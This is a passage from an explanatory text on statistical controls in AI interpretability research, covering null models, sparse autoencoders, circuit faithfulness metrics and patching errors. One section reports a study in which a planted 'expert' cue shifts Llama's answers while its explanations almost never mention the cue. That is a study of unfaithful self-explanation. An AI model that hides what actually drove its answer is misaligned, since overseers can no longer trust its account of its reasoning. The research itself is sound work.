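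If 3 of 99 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The added 1s count the trained network as one more random draw. If it were one, it would be as likely as any of the *B* random networks to score highest, so it would beat them all with probability 1/(*B* + 1). Without the added 1s, a researcher whose network beat all 20 random ones would report *p* = 0, although this would happen by chance one time in 21.

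With this formula, the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen threshold for any number of draws. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100, so a stricter threshold requires more draws. The test needn't take much compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that shuffling labels, rotating activations and randomising one layer require no retraining of the network, and that several nulls take at most one extra pass through it.

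The guarantee covers only the hypothesis that the observed network is a random draw like the others. Nobody believes this of a trained network, so rejecting it is less informative than it sounds. A trained network differs from random ones in its embeddings, weight sizes and many other properties, and any of these differences could raise a score even if the claimed mechanism is absent.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each. The first task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer, using ten-fold cross-validation (repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest). Probes on the trained network did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random networks at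 any layer. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one at each layer. The trained network's advantage did grow towards the later layers.

In the second task, the probe had to identify the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. Every layer was more accurate than always giving the most common answer, but only the middle layers were significantly more accurate than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

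The third task came from a study by Gurnee and Tegmark of whether language models contain a map of the world. The probe had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings. With the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45). After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained network did slightly better than the random ones in its deeper layers, and by the last few layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores.

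A gap of 25 standard deviations can be small in R² if the random networks all score nearly the same. The gap also has more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what is in its embeddings, but a network that passed the embeddings along unchanged would keep their R² of 0.45 and also beat random layers that had lowered it to 0.38. To support the conclusion, the trained layers have to beat the embeddings as well as the random layers.

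The sentiment test measures only how much more a probe can read from the trained network than from the random ones. Both kinds of network contain information about sentiment, so the result does not show that BERT lacks it.

The difference in probe accuracy between the trained and random networks can be near zero even if the trained network does compute sentiment. The trained network might combine many words into a single direction that later layers use, while a probe on the random network assembles the same answer from scattered traces of individual words. If both probes are equally accurate, the test will not distinguish the networks. A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that the two accuracies are equal. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the contrast would be more useful for a property that a linear probe cannot read directly from the tokens. One example might be whether a sentence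 contains an odd number of negations.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers judge SAEs partly by whether a person or a language model can describe what their features respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether features from random networks would pass the same test. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they did this but kept the trained embeddings, and a third was the network before training. As a negative control, they fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

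For 100 features from each SAE, a language model read passages that activated each feature and wrote a description of it. The model then had to use the description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks with similar accuracy.

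Heap and colleagues found that features in trained and random networks differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, so it can get a high score even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

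These results don't hold everywhere. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found clear differences, one in a single-layer language model and the other in models trained on chess games. They suggest that language differs from chess because a concept in language is often tied to a few rare words, so the input already has the sparse structure that an SAE is designed to find.

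The main reply from researchers who work on SAEs seems to have been informal. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated procedure for describing features. This is largely compatible with the paper's conclusion that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation.

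Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the activations. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest as usual. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Most tests used SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

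The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. With about 160 features active per token, the soft-frozen version of one design explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. In another design, descriptions of the features were 88% accurate for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the fully trained one. Another test involved editing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78.

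Soft-frozen SAEs are not really random, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a different direction learned from the data. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. Versions with a fully frozen part give a cleaner comparison. They did worse, explaining only 58% or 60% of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing facts.

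The fully frozen SAEs came closest on sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. With 225 active features, an SAE with a frozen decoder reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and an SAE with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point to a selection effect, since the researcher picks the best feature for each concept from tens of thousands, and some will correlate with the concept by chance.

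Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features occurred much more often than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss most of the true features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against SAEs.

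Other work supports that reading. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits the metrics in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two metrics failed several checks, and the others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed, so small gaps between trained and random SAEs are hard to interpret. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. With limited compute, reconstruction could seem to level off while the similarity between two SAEs' feature directions was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

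### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The result of Eftekharizadeh's study of how language models explain their own answers depended on the choice of null. A sentence before each multiple-choice question claimed that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 percentage points, but only 0.4% of the model's explanations mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produced the explanation nevertheless used the cue.

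For each item, Eftekharizadeh recorded how the activations changed when the cue named a different wrong option, and used these changes to fit a direction for every pair of options. The fitted directions predicted the changes in unseen items with an R² of 0.95. Eftekharizadeh then erased the activations' component along the relevant direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and measured how the probabilities for the first word of the explanation shifted. On a scale where changing the cue itself counts as 1, the effect was 0.0028 (95% confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035).

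This was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it was statistically clear and larger than the effect of covariance-matched random directions with each of three random seeds. Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the option labels separately for each item and fitted new directions with the same procedure. Erasing these directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The claim failed because the rule set before the test required a null to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval.

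The size of the edits doesn't explain the failure. Two directions of equal length can remove different amounts from the activations, because the activations may extend further along one than the other. Eftekharizadeh found that the typical scrambled edit was between 0.83 and 1.04 times as large as the real one. In Llama-3.2-1B, a related intervention passed all the pre-set criteria, but the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. That success is hard to interpret, because a larger edit might well have a larger effect whatever it represents.

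The scrambled null may be too strict. Scrambling changes the labels but not the activation differences, and each scrambled direction is a weighted sum of those differences. The named options account for about 95% of the variation in the differences, so a scrambled direction probably still contains information about the cue. Erasing it may therefore have some of the same effect as erasing the real direction. The result shows that the effect is not specific to the fitted direction, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the explanation uses the cue.

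In the same study, a comparison with random components also weakened a result that would otherwise have looked like strong evidence for a small circuit. In an early experiment with 35 items and a different kind of cue, the 24 most important of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components matched for layer and type. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the whole sequence of tokens instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

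### Nulls that are too hard to beat

A null can also be so strict that a real mechanism fails the test. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes several cases from research on how models refuse harmful requests. One case concerned whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies within a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space spanned by directions that separate different kinds of moral content. The statistic was the fraction of the refusal direction's length that lies inside this subspace, and the null was the same fraction for covariance-matched random directions.

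In some popular models this null saturates, meaning that its scores are so close to the maximum that a real effect has little room to exceed them. A single dimension holds 59% of the variance of the activations in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. Random directions that match the covariance nearly all point along the dominant dimensions. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between two such directions was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo. In Qwen, two directions would therefore have to be practically identical to count as unusually similar.

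The extent of the problem can be measured with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the activations, it is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and a single direction with all the variance gives 1. The ratio was 43 in OLMo, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen. Rescaling every dimension to have the same variance raised the ratios to 94, 89 and 39, so the null can again vary across many directions.

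Other repairs besides rescaling are defensible, but they can lead to different conclusions. In one test, the refusal direction scored 0.20 after rescaling, above the controls at 0.10. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed each dimension with more than 5% of the variance, the refusal direction scored 0.21, well below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The conclusion reversed almost entirely because the controls' scores changed. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at another position or with another prompt format, because no adjustment to the null can be trusted.

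A positive control, a case where the mechanism is known to be present, can show that a null is too strict. Reblitz-Richardson took moral directions that should lie largely within the moral subspace, held each one out and tested it against the others. At the token where OLMo decides whether to refuse, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile of the null was 0.557. Directions known to be moral would have failed the test, so a low score for the refusal direction could not show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

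This time the null was high because the activations at that token use few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. No single dimension was responsible, and rescaling lowered the null only to 0.52. In a space of *d* equally important dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/*d* of its squared length inside any three-dimensional subspace. The typical score for a random direction is therefore about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, which is also what the moral directions scored. With 4,000 effective dimensions, a random direction would typically score about 0.03, and the same positive control would have passed easily. At the tokens that contain the request itself, OLMo's participation ratio is 40 or more, so the test has a better chance of working there.

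The evidence for these failures comes from one author's research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models studied. A low participation ratio is only a warning sign. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was 12.8 at the equivalent token, but the positive control still beat the null. Running the positive control is therefore safer than relying on a cut-off for the ratio.

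Whether a null is too strict can also depend on the statistic. Reblitz-Richardson edited Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction associated with harmfulness, and none of 100 replies flipped between complying and refusing. Random edits of the same size flipped many of the borderline replies, with a 95th percentile across 20 random directions of 61% or 83%, depending on the edit size. By this count, the harm direction did far worse than the null. But counting flips concealed a consistent effect. The harm direction shifted every reply towards the safe side, while the random edits flipped replies by pushing the model's preference towards zero from wherever it started.

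## Choosing the test statistic

Reblitz-Richardson's two measures of the same edits pointed to opposite conclusions, so a result can depend on the test statistic, the number that measures how well the data fit the mechanism claim. A good statistic separates cases where the claimed mechanism is present from cases where it is absent, but all the common ones can look good without it:

| Statistic | What it measures | How it can look good without the claimed mechanism |
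|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | How often a probe reads a property correctly from the activations | The information is there, but the network doesn't use it |
| Logit difference | How far the right answer's logit is above that of one wrong answer | A third answer is more likely than either |
| Probability | How likely the right answer is | An intervention suppresses rival answers for an unrelated reason |
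| KL divergence | How far a circuit's output probabilities are from the model's | The circuit reaches the same output by another route |
| Faithfulness | How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces alone | Several different circuits can reproduce it |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | How often swapping a supposed variable between inputs changes the answer as predicted | A search finds a direction that controls the output by another route |
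| Automated explanation score | How well a language model predicts a feature's activity from a description | The construction of the test items gives away the answers |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which a model gives the predicted answer after the researcher replaces part of its activations on one input with the values from the other. For example, suppose the claim is that a direction in GPT-2's activations stores which name occurred twice. The researcher runs the model on a sentence that repeats "John", but sets that direction to its value from a sentence that repeats "Mary". If the claim is right, the model should now answer "John" instead of "Mary". Researchers usually find the direction by optimising this same accuracy, so a high score may come from the search rather than from a variable the network uses.

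### Two circuits in opposite order

The output metrics can disagree even about a single sentence. Suppose the full model and two circuits give these probabilities:

| | "Mary" | "John" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Circuit A | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Circuit B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. It is 3.4 for the full model, 3.4 for circuit A and 2.4 for circuit B, so circuit A looks perfect. The KL divergence is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the model's probability for each outcome and *q* is the circuit's. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. If all other words are treated as one outcome, the divergence is 1.50 for circuit A and 0.01 for circuit B, so circuit B looks far better. Circuit B is also closer to the model on the probability of "Mary".

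The right metric depends on the claim. Circuit A preserves the model's preference between the two names, but it almost never produces either of them. It could be a good account of how the model chooses between names but a poor account of how it completes the sentence.

Zhang and Nanda compared metrics for activation patching in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and recommended the logit difference over probability. One of their reasons was that a probability cannot fall below zero. If corrupting the input has already made the right answer very unlikely, a component that suppresses that answer can barely lower its probability further.

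### Computing faithfulness

Researchers often turn an output metric into a faithfulness score with the formula

*F* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(M) is the metric's average for the full model, *m*(C) is its average for the circuit with everything else ablated, and *m*(∅) is its average with every component ablated. In GPT-2's name task, the full model's logit gap was 3.56 and the circuit's was about 3.10. Faithfulness is 87% if ablating everything leaves a gap of 0, and 82% (2.10/2.56) if it leaves a gap of 1.

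A ratio of averages can hide large errors on individual inputs. A circuit whose gap is 3 too large on half the sentences and 3 too small on the other half gets a perfect score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring the distance between the circuit's score and the model's on each input before averaging.

Faithfulness can also exceed 100%, because components outside the circuit may suppress the behaviour. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 20-neuron circuits that predict a word in simple stories had an average faithfulness of 101%, and 14 of 16 scored at least 95%. But ablating the circuit reduced the word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. At least three circuits therefore scored 95% or more even though the model kept more than a fifth of the word's probability without them. A claim that the model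 relies on a circuit needs both the faithfulness score and the effect of ablation.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a reversal like the one above among six discovery algorithms applied to GPT-2's name task. The circuit from edge attribution patching scored 1.00 on how much behaviour patching it restored, and 0.88 on how well it performed with everything else set to zero. The circuit from another algorithm, CDT, scored 0.89 and 1.00. A researcher who saw only the second score would have ranked CDT's circuit first, even though none of CDT's most important heads were in the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. Edge attribution patching found 60% of the published circuit's heads. A third algorithm found the most, 67%, but its circuit scored only 0.22 with everything else set to zero. Each algorithm ran with one seed, and the published circuit may not be the true one.

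### What to put in place of a missing activation

Running a circuit alone means giving its components some input from the parts that are missing. Suppose a component's activation is 11 on half the inputs and 9 on the other half, and that the logit gap rises by 1 for each unit of activation. For an input where the activation is 11, the common replacements have these effects:

- Zero: the gap falls by 11.
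- Mean (10): the gap falls by 1.
- Resampled, meaning taken from another input: the gap falls by 2 if that input is of the other kind, and doesn't change if it is of the same kind.

Zero ablation here mostly removes a constant that carries no information about the input. The ablation may still show that later layers depend on the constant, but that would not show that the component distinguishes between inputs.

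Li and Janson proposed a fourth option, optimal ablation, in 2024. It replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. On the data used to choose that constant, the component therefore cannot look more important than it would under zero or mean ablation. When researchers test a circuit this way, they fit a constant for every component outside the circuit, and these constants can help the circuit reproduce the behaviour. For a fair comparison, they must fit constants in the same way for any rival or random circuit.

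How the input is corrupted also matters. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings could identify different components than swapping its key words for similar ones. They preferred swapping because it keeps activations closer to their normal range. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

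Across the 15,840 specifications in Mahale's study, the metric affected the final claim more than any other choice, but it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. The combination of ablation method and corrupted input accounted for 79%. Standardising that combination would therefore make circuits more similar in size without making researchers' conclusions agree much more often.

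### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. It estimates every component's effect from the gradient of the metric at the starting activation, and assumes that this gradient stays the same throughout the patch.

Suppose the logit gap depends on an activation *a* as 2*a* − *a*², and the patch changes *a* from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 2, so a linear estimate of the effect is 2 × 2 = 4. The true effect is 0, because the gap rises and then falls back to its starting value. More inputs of the same kind would not reduce the error, because it is systematic.

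Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Their reliability score is the absolute value of the first term divided by that of the estimate. In the example, H is −2 and the first term is ½ × 2 × (−2) × 2 = −4, so the score is 1, a warning that the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding −4 to the estimate gives the true effect exactly, though only because the example has no remainder.

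Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component, but Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises in the layers after it. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

Their method takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass through the network. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The method always estimates the result of ordinary activation patching on one component at a time, so any problem with the replacement activation or the metric also affects the corrected estimate. The estimate also leaves out interactions between components patched together.

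### The subspace patching illusion

Even exact patching can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction or subspace can change the output exactly as predicted while working through a normally dormant pathway.

A network with three hidden units is a simple example. For an input *x*, the first and third units equal *x*, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network computes it entirely through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second never varies, although changing it would change the output.

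We now patch the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. With *x* = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With *x* = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second input into the first raises the average of the first two units from 0.5 to 2.5 and leaves their difference unchanged. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if *x* had been 5. This direction would have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy even though it plays no part in the network's normal computation.

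One check is to patch again after removing the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues discuss what further evidence would support a patched subspace, and they do not conclude that subspace patching is useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed a widely used method for finding such subspaces, published a reply in 2024. Geiger had also co-authored the conference version of the original paper. Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it can also cover explanations that most people would accept as correct. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues had found in real models to the way that team trained and evaluated the subspaces. The disagreement is mainly about which cases should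 count as illusions. The three-unit example still shows that a correct change in output does not identify the pathway that produced it.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues turned several informal criteria for a good circuit into hypothesis tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were in tiny models made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into network weights, so the true circuit is known. One model reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models: the GPT-2 name circuit, a GPT-2 circuit for choosing a later year, an induction circuit that repeats sequences from earlier in the text, and a docstring circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

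| Test | Null hypothesis | Result that favours the circuit | Circuits it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Null retained | Both compiled |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its original scores | Null retained | Both compiled; induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant one would in over 90% of cases | Null retained for every edge | Both compiled; induction; possibly docstring |
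| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Null rejected | All four discovered, against random circuits of some sizes |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Null rejected | All four against circuits from the rest of the model; all but docstring against circuits from the whole model |

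In the first three tests, failing to reject the null hypothesis favours the circuit. (The caption to the paper's results states the reverse, but this contradicts the definitions of the tests.) A bad circuit is therefore more likely to pass when the sample is small. Consider a circuit that outscores the model on only 30% of inputs, which should fail the equivalence test. The circuit passes 89% of the time with 20 inputs, but only about 10% of the time with 200.

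Some of the samples were small. The induction circuit passed the independence test, with a p-value of 0.67, on 40 sequences, and the compiled circuit that reverses sequences passed it on six. Shi and colleagues say in an appendix that they could not really run the equivalence test on the compiled circuits, because these gave exactly the same outputs as their models. They also acknowledge that they did not study the rate of false negatives.

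The equivalence test also doesn't depend on how large the differences are. With enough inputs, a circuit that scores a tiny amount below the model on every input will fail, while one that scores far too high on half of them and far too low on the rest will pass.

The usual correction for multiple tests makes it easier for a circuit to pass as minimal. Shi and colleagues divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges, so the larger the circuit, the stronger the evidence needed to declare any one edge unnecessary. The tests on the two GPT-2 circuits still had enough power to find unnecessary edges. Removing about 20% of the edges in the name circuit, and about half of those in the years circuit, left faithfulness roughly unchanged. The docstring result is unclear, because the main text counts that circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly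 more than irrelevant ones.

The usual remedy in statistics is to reverse the null hypothesis. A researcher can choose in advance the largest acceptable difference between circuit and model, and make the null hypothesis that the true difference is larger. Rejecting the null hypothesis then supports the circuit, and is harder to do with a small sample.

The sufficiency and partial necessity tests already work in this direction. With 100 random circuits, the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of them to pass. The name and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model, and the other two circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% as many.

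Whether a circuit passes still depends on which activations replace the originals. When Shi and colleagues used activations from similar sentences, knocking out the entire GPT-2 model damaged performance on the name and years tasks less than knocking out just the circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

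### Error rates when the mechanism is known

Researchers can measure a statistic's error rates only on models whose mechanism they already know, by counting how often wrong circuits pass the test and true ones fail it. The two compiled circuits of Shi and colleagues are too few to estimate the false negative rate, and they provide no information about false positives.

InterpBench is a larger collection of small, partly artificial transformers with known circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench models and four tasks whose circuits researchers had already described in ordinary trained models. They took pairs of equal-sized circuits and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on unseen prompts or, for the years task, how often it gave a valid year. A metric misranks a pair if it gives the better score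 to the circuit that does worse on this measure.

For circuits found by four automated methods, KL divergence misranked these shares of pairs:

| Replacement activation | InterpBench models | Ordinary trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Changing the metric made little difference. With resampled activations in the ordinary models, the rate was 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. When Geng and colleagues made wrong circuits by replacing some of a known circuit's components, the rates across all 14 tasks were 3.7% for KL divergence, 6.1% for logit difference and 5.2% for probability difference. Sometimes the same worse circuit scored better on all three metrics, so agreement among them does not guarantee that the better-scoring circuit is the better one.

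Comparing InterpBench's true circuits with altered copies gives the closest thing to a false positive rate. KL divergence misranked 0% to 9% of these pairs, depending on the task, when activations were replaced with resampled values, and 0% to 77% when they were replaced with zeros. In one task with zeros, it misranked 72% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

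Many of the errors were small. With resampling, the median misranked pair of altered circuits in the ordinary models differed by one percentage point, or three of 300 runs. Geng and colleagues also always used resampled activations to decide which circuit was better, which gives resampling an advantage over the mean and zeros. Some of the higher error rates for those two may come from switching replacements between the two measurements.

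Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, in which a circuit's components behave differently because the signals around them are unnatural. For each of 100 misranked pairs, they searched for a set of original signals that would correct the ranking when restored. In 96 pairs, they found a set that also worked on unseen prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the natural comparison is with how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking. They also caution that agreement with the model's answers does not prove that a circuit is the model's mechanism.

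Other work on known mechanisms evaluates methods for finding circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the edges that each method wrongly includes or leaves out in InterpBench. These counts don't give the rate at which a faithfulness threshold would accept a wrong circuit.

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a real model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) does this by letting examples of one behaviour update only a designated set of added components. The circuit must then lie within that set, although nobody knows which of the components it uses. The whole set can fail a sufficiency test even when a smaller part of it passes, because some components may suppress the behaviour. Testing the whole set as a single circuit could therefore give a false negative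 even though the set contains the circuit.

Several common statistics seem to have no comparable error rates. Geng and colleagues compare pairs of circuits, which does not show how often a wrong circuit would pass a fixed threshold such as 90% faithfulness. No one appears to have reported false positive and false negative rates for probe accuracy, interchange-intervention accuracy or automated explanation scores across a representative set of known mechanisms.

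### Scoring an explanation without reading it

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem with automated explanation scores in the test items. In one such test, called fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a feature's description. Heap and colleagues used fuzzing on random networks. Neuronpedia, a public website about features, stores the results of many of these tests.

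Its positive passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, which was on the ninth token in 91% of cases. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore does not need a description. Chen calculated that this rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative items) of 97.9% over 1,001 stored runs covering 500 features. The language models, which had the descriptions, scored 83.8%.

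Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the program that produced them, inferring which version was in use. If the marks in the negative items were instead placed at random, the rule would score 88.0%, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule, which only counts the marks, regardless of position, scored 96.9%.

The language models rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the few items where it gives the wrong answer, so they may not have been using this shortcut. A pre-registered test with another scorer also did not show that cropping passages around the peak changed which features had the best explanations. A high score on these items is still weak evidence for a description, because a scorer could get it without using the description.

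A similar problem affects simulation, in which a language model predicts a feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI's benchmark for neurons lists the passages with the strongest activations first. Chen's rule, which predicts activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere, gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so the comparison favours it.

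Chen's remedy is to report each score next to the best score from a rule that doesn't use the explanation, and to repeat the test with shuffled explanations. On ordinary text cut at random points, the commercial model Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations of 49 features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Differences like these are much better evidence than a score alone that a description contains information about a feature, though they do not show that the network uses the feature.

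### Metrics as support for causal claims

Researchers often leave this last step unstated. *Position* audited ten well-known interpretability papers for the assumptions connecting their metrics to their causal claims. Five used a metric such as faithfulness as causal support without stating those assumptions separately, three did so in part, and two treated the metric and the assumptions separately. Those two were both about the failings of such methods, and one was the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

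A second audit of 30 papers found the same substitution in 19 under a strict rule for settling disagreements between the two coders, and in 26 under a permissive one. The coders agreed on 77% of papers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.43. They also saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, but abstracts have little room for assumptions, so this is almost no evidence about the full papers. The first audit included the main texts and also found no such section, but only one person coded it and the papers were not a random sample.

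*Position* proposes that researchers list the assumptions behind any causal claim, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed. For the GPT-2 name circuit, the list would include that no other pathway contributes to the behaviour, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the logit gap measures what the model is doing. Shi and colleagues' independence test is relevant to the first assumption, and the name circuit failed that test.

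## Choosing the rival explanations

Each assumption behind a causal claim rules out another explanation of the same result. If a researcher assumes that no other pathway contributes to GPT-2's performance on the name task, the rival explanation is that another pathway does contribute. A claim about a mechanism gains support when it predicts the data better than its rivals, but very little if those rivals were never plausible.

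Sergent and colleagues, for example, played a vowel in noise at several volumes to twenty people and recorded their brain activity from the scalp to learn whether responses to a faint sound vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states. They compared a two-state model with a graded model, in which the response rises smoothly with volume, and a null model, in which volume makes no difference. Van Rooyen (2026) later repeated the comparison in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*. Each model's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to held-out trials, measured in nats. A lead of one nat means that the probability was about 2.7 times higher.

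In the period that most favoured two states, the graded model led the null model by 13 to 18 nats per batch of about 180 trials, a factor of at least 400,000. The two-state model led the graded model by 0.43 to 0.53 nats, a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Anyone who compared the two-state model only with the null model would have found overwhelming evidence for two states, but nearly all of it would have supported the graded model just as well.

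Including the null model also made the two-state model look better against its serious rival. The study's main statistic was the estimated probability that the two-state model fits the most people best, adjusted for the possibility that all the models are equally common. It was 0.999 with all three models, but 0.81 to 0.86 when van Rooyen left out the null. The null fitted so badly that, with it included, the models clearly weren't equally common, so the adjustment had almost no effect.

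As with null models, reporting only the rivals that an explanation beats is a selection effect. Requiring the explanation to beat every rival tested prevents this, but doesn't rule out rivals that nobody thought of. A rival can also lose because the researcher put less effort into fitting it.

### Model recovery

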